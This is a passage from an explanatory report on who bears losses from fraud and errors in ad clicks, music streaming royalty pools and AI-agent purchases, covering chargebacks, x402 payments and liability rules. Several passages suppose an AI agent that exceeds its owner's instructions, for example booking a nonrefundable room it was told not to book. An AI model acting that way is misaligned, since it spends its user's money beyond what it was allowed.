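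Advertisers need this report because Google freezes each campaign's ordinary figures at the end of the month, according to Google's *About invalid traffic*. A later credit reduces the bill but leaves the fake clicks in those figures. An advertiser that gets its $1,000 back may still spend more on the source of the fake clicks next month, because the ordinary report makes that source look better than it was.

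Publishers bear some of the losses from fraud they didn't commit. Google's *Invalid traffic* accepts that outsiders can send fake traffic to a site without the publisher's knowledge, but still holds the publisher responsible. Google may reduce the publisher's estimated earnings or close its account. Rijo (2026), in *Invalid traffic can wipe out unpaid Google ad revenue, MonetizeMore warns*, reports MonetizeMore's warning that a publisher can lose all of its unpaid Google earnings this way. MonetizeMore sells protection against invalid traffic, so the warning also advertises its product.

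This policy gives publishers a strong reason to avoid suspicious sellers of traffic. But it is much less fair to a small site that a rival attacks with bots, since the site may be unable to stop the attack.

### How a shared royalty pool spreads the loss

Music streaming has gone further than advertising, because software now makes some of the songs and also plays them. Each month, a streaming service shares part of its revenue among the owners of the music, roughly in proportion to their plays, rather than paying a fixed price per play.

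Suppose a service has $700,000 to share and people play 200 million songs. Each play earns 0.35 cents, and a singer with a million plays gets $3,500. A fraudster then adds 10 million fake plays:

| | Without fake plays | With fake plays |
|---|---|---|
| Total plays | 200 million | 210 million |
| Payment per play | 0.35 cents | 0.333 cents |
| Singer with a million plays | $3,500 | $3,333 |
| All honest artists | $700,000 | $666,667 |
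| Fraudster | $0 | $33,333 |

The service pays out $700,000 with or without the fraud, so the honest artists lose everything the fraudster gains. The singer loses $167 and receives no sign of it, whereas an advertiser that pays for a fake click has an invoice to examine.

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, exploited this system from 2017 to 2024. He used up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time to play AI-generated songs, according to Compton's *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (2026). Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026) puts his royalties at $8,091,843.64 and his catalog at hundreds of thousands of songs.

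WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports that the bots played songs 80.9 million times in one month of 2023. Spread evenly over 200,000 songs, that would be about 400 plays each, too few to make any one song look suspicious. Without AI, Smith would have needed people to write and record the songs.

A music distributor flagged Smith's plays as abuse in March 2018, Novaknown reports, but the payments continued for years. Prosecutors say Smith lied when services asked him about suspicious activity.

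On 19 March 2026, Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. On 6 October, the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) adds that prosecutors had wanted nearly four years and that Smith agreed to return the $8 million. Smith told the court that he hoped to work in audio production after prison so that he could pay it back. The artists may therefore wait a long time for their money, or never receive it.

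Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme had barely affected any artist, which may be true for most of them. If a million artists had shared the loss equally, each would have lost about $8 over seven years. Nobody would sue to recover that amount, even though the total was $8 million.

Deezer, a French streaming service, says it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Such tracks account for only 1–3% of plays, but up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. These figures suggest that fake plays of AI music make up at most about 2.6% of all plays on Deezer. The estimate is rough because the 1–3% figure is more recent than the 85% figure, and it covers only the AI music and fraud that Deezer detected. Deezer also has a commercial interest in these figures, because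 it sells its AI detector to other companies.

Deezer excludes the fake plays it detects from the royalty calculation. This protects other artists better than prosecuting the fraud later, because the money never leaves the royalty pool.

An agent marketplace could easily recreate the problem. If it shared a fixed monthly reward among developers according to how many payments their services received, a developer who paid their own service would take money from every honest developer. The marketplace would pay out the same amount as before and might not notice.

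### When an agent buys the wrong thing

Most agent purchases involve an ordinary price instead of a shared pool, so the buyer bears the loss first. Whether the buyer can pass it on depends on what went wrong and how the agent paid.

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent planning a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The airline's agent makes a counteroffer that drops the checked bags, and the family's agent accepts it. Nobody steals anything, and every company supplies what the agent ordered.

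Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of an AI company, writes that no rule yet decides who should pay for this. The loss could fall on the traveller, the agent's provider, the airline, the platform that ranked the options or the payment company. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the question "wide open" in June, and Bramwell's *Can You Get Your Money Back* (2026) called the legal protections "murky" in October.

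ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service OpenAI launched in November 2026, lets agents pay shops but avoids part of the problem by asking the user to approve each purchase. According to Wagman, its terms leave shops responsible for delivery and returns and preserve the protections that come with the user's card. The terms don't make clear who pays if the agent misunderstands its instructions. Approval gives the user a chance to catch a mistake, such as a booking for the wrong weekend, but it helps less if people get used to approving everything.

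Older US laws protect card users, but Congress didn't write them for software that shops. The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit-card holder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. It also lets the cardholder dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or weren't as agreed. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers unauthorised debit payments, but not a seller's failure to deliver. Debit-card users depend on their bank and the card networks' rules for that.

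The debit law also makes an exception for customers who give someone else the means to use their account. That person's payments don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop them. A court might apply this exception to an agent that spent more than its owner allowed, in which case the owner would bear the loss. It might instead decide that software isn't a "person" under the Act.

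PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports on a banking conference where speakers discussed these differences between credit and debit cards. An enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, but a court could disagree.

British law is more generous in some cases. Under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a credit-card company shares the seller's liability for misrepresentation or breach of contract on purchases of more than £100 and up to £30,000. Since October 2024, banks have also had to refund most people tricked by fraudsters into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sender's and recipient's banks splitting the cost. These refund rules don't cover card or stablecoin payments, and they were designed for cases where the fraudster deceives a person rather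 than an agent.

Most of these protections are for consumers. A company whose agent buys freight prices would depend mainly on its contracts.

### Chargebacks, stablecoins and guarantees

A chargeback is the forced reversal of a card payment. The buyer complains to the bank that issued the card, and that bank takes the money back from the seller's bank. The seller can then contest the reversal with evidence, such as proof of delivery. If a fake seller has disappeared, the loss normally falls on the payment company or bank that signed it up, which therefore has a reason to check new sellers.

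An x402 payment has no such step, so the buyer can recover the money only if the seller sends it back, which a seller that delivered nothing is unlikely to do. The buyer could sue, but may know only the address of the seller's wallet.

A marketplace could offer its own guarantee and refund buyers itself. The table shows who would probably bear the loss under each arrangement, assuming that the guarantee covers failed deliveries:

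| What goes wrong | Consumer credit card | x402 payment | Marketplace guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fake seller delivers nothing | Seller's payment company | Buyer | Marketplace |
| A seller lies about what it supplies | Seller, if the buyer wins the dispute | Buyer | Marketplace or seller |
| A thief takes control of the agent | Usually the seller, or the card issuer if the payment passed an identity check such as 3-D Secure | Buyer | Depends on the terms |
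| The agent exceeds its instructions and the seller delivers | Unsettled | Buyer, unless the agent's provider pays | Depends on the terms |

Reversible payments create losses too. A seller of freight price data can't take the information back, so a dishonest buyer could read it and then claim a refund by saying it never arrived. If 5% of buyers did this, a seller that needs one cent per sale would have to charge about 1.05 cents. Honest buyers would pay the difference, much as honest publishers earn less when advertisers cut their bids because of fake clicks.

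A refund guarantee can also create a new way to steal. Suppose a marketplace refunds failed purchases from its own funds. An operator could buy from itself for one cent, report that nothing arrived and collect a refund. Its selling wallet would still have the original cent, so the operator would gain one cent each time, or $10,000 over a million purchases. Operators that buy from themselves usually need someone to reward a high transaction count, but here they profit directly from the refund.

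The marketplace can remove most of this profit by taking refunds from the seller's unpaid earnings. The operator would then get back only its own money. To do this, the marketplace has to hold payments for a few days, as ad networks do. Honest sellers would wait longer for their income, and x402's instant settlement would lose some of its appeal.

### Losses too small to dispute

Even a strong claim to a refund is useless if pursuing it costs more than the loss. A dispute is worth starting only if the amount claimed, multiplied by the chance of winning, exceeds the cost of the dispute.

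Suppose a company's agent makes 100,000 purchases a month at one cent each, the median price in the Anduin data, and 5% of them fail. The company loses $50. If the failures are spread evenly over 500 sellers, each seller owes it 10 cents. With an even chance of winning, a dispute is worth pursuing only if it costs less than 5 cents. No employee can investigate a claim for that price, so the company bears the loss. A dishonest seller can take one cent from each of 500,000 buyers and make $5,000.

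Advertisers already give up on much larger sums. In *I spent $220 on Google app ads*, Abe (2026) describes two weeks of ads for a small puzzle app. Google billed him for 56 installs, but he found only 13 real people among them, so each real user cost about $17 instead of $4. Another 33 installs, which cost about $130 at the average price, looked like the work of a bot farm. He found them by examining the raw records of individual phones, which few advertisers would do for $130.

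The AdTrader settlement also suggests that people rarely claim small refunds. The administrator emailed 870,509 advertisers and sent postcards to another 191,154 addresses. By the final hearing, it had received 84,335 claims and accepted 4,838, which is less than 1% of the number of advertisers it emailed. The average award was $430, though some advertisers without an accepted claim may have been owed almost nothing, and others still had time to correct a rejected one. Even so, the settlement shows that when a loss is spread across many advertisers, little of the money may return to them, even if a court has arranged the refund.

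Agents could make complaining cheaper. An agent that notices a missing reply could file a claim by itself for a fraction of a cent. But dishonest agents could file false claims just as cheaply, and sellers would bear many small losses that they couldn't afford to contest.

Marketplaces are better placed than buyers or sellers to detect fraud because they can combine complaints. A buyer loses only a cent on a failed purchase, but half a million such complaints about one seller amount to a $5,000 fraud, which is worth the marketplace's time to investigate. But a marketplace that doesn't have to refund buyers may have little reason to investigate, especially if it earns a fee on every sale.

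### What card fraud suggests about liability

Card companies faced a similar problem with counterfeit cards. Criminals copied cards' magnetic stripes and used the copies in shops. Chips are much harder to copy, but they protect a payment only if the card has one and the shop's terminal reads it. Shops had little reason to buy new terminals while card issuers paid for the fraud.

In October 2015 the major card networks changed the rule in the United States. As Wagman describes it, the party that had not adopted chip technology now bore certain losses from counterfeit cards. A shop with an old terminal could lose money that its customer's bank used to lose, but it could remove that risk by buying a new terminal.

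The rule suited this kind of fraud unusually well because the payment record showed whether the terminal had read the chip, so the parties didn't have to argue about anyone's judgement. The networks could also enforce it, because they already moved money between the banks. The rule didn't help with online purchases, where no terminal reads the chip, and much of the fraud moved there.

Some agent mistakes would fit a rule like this. Suppose a signed record shows that the traveller told the agent never to book anything nonrefundable without asking, and the agent booked a nonrefundable room anyway. The agent's provider could have prevented the mistake by checking each booking against the record, so it is reasonable to make the provider pay. But if the traveller asked only for "a nice hotel near the beach", no record can show whether booking a hotel 40 minutes away was a mistake or a fair reading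 of a vague request.

If providers had to pay for every disappointing purchase, they would probably ask users to approve every purchase, which would defeat much of the purpose of an agent. A narrower rule could make providers responsible only for purchases that break limits software can check, such as price, date and refund terms. Users would then bear the losses from their own vague instructions and have a reason to write clearer ones.

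Wagman argues that the companies now writing the technical standards are unlikely to settle liability well, because each would prefer the loss to fall on someone else. The history of ad refunds supports this. Google set the time limit for complaints, decided which clicks deserved a credit and changed its contracts to avoid group lawsuits. The card networks are a partial counterexample. They are private companies that did impose a useful rule, but they could do so because shops and banks needed to accept cards.

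x402 has no comparable authority. A facilitator can refuse to handle a dishonest seller's payments, but the seller can move to another facilitator, and nobody can reverse the earlier payments. If card rules become strict for agents while stablecoin payments stay final, fake sellers will have a reason to ask for stablecoins, just as counterfeiters had a reason to move online. Buyers would then bear most of the losses from cent-sized purchases, unless the marketplaces where they find sellers hold back some of the sellers' earnings.
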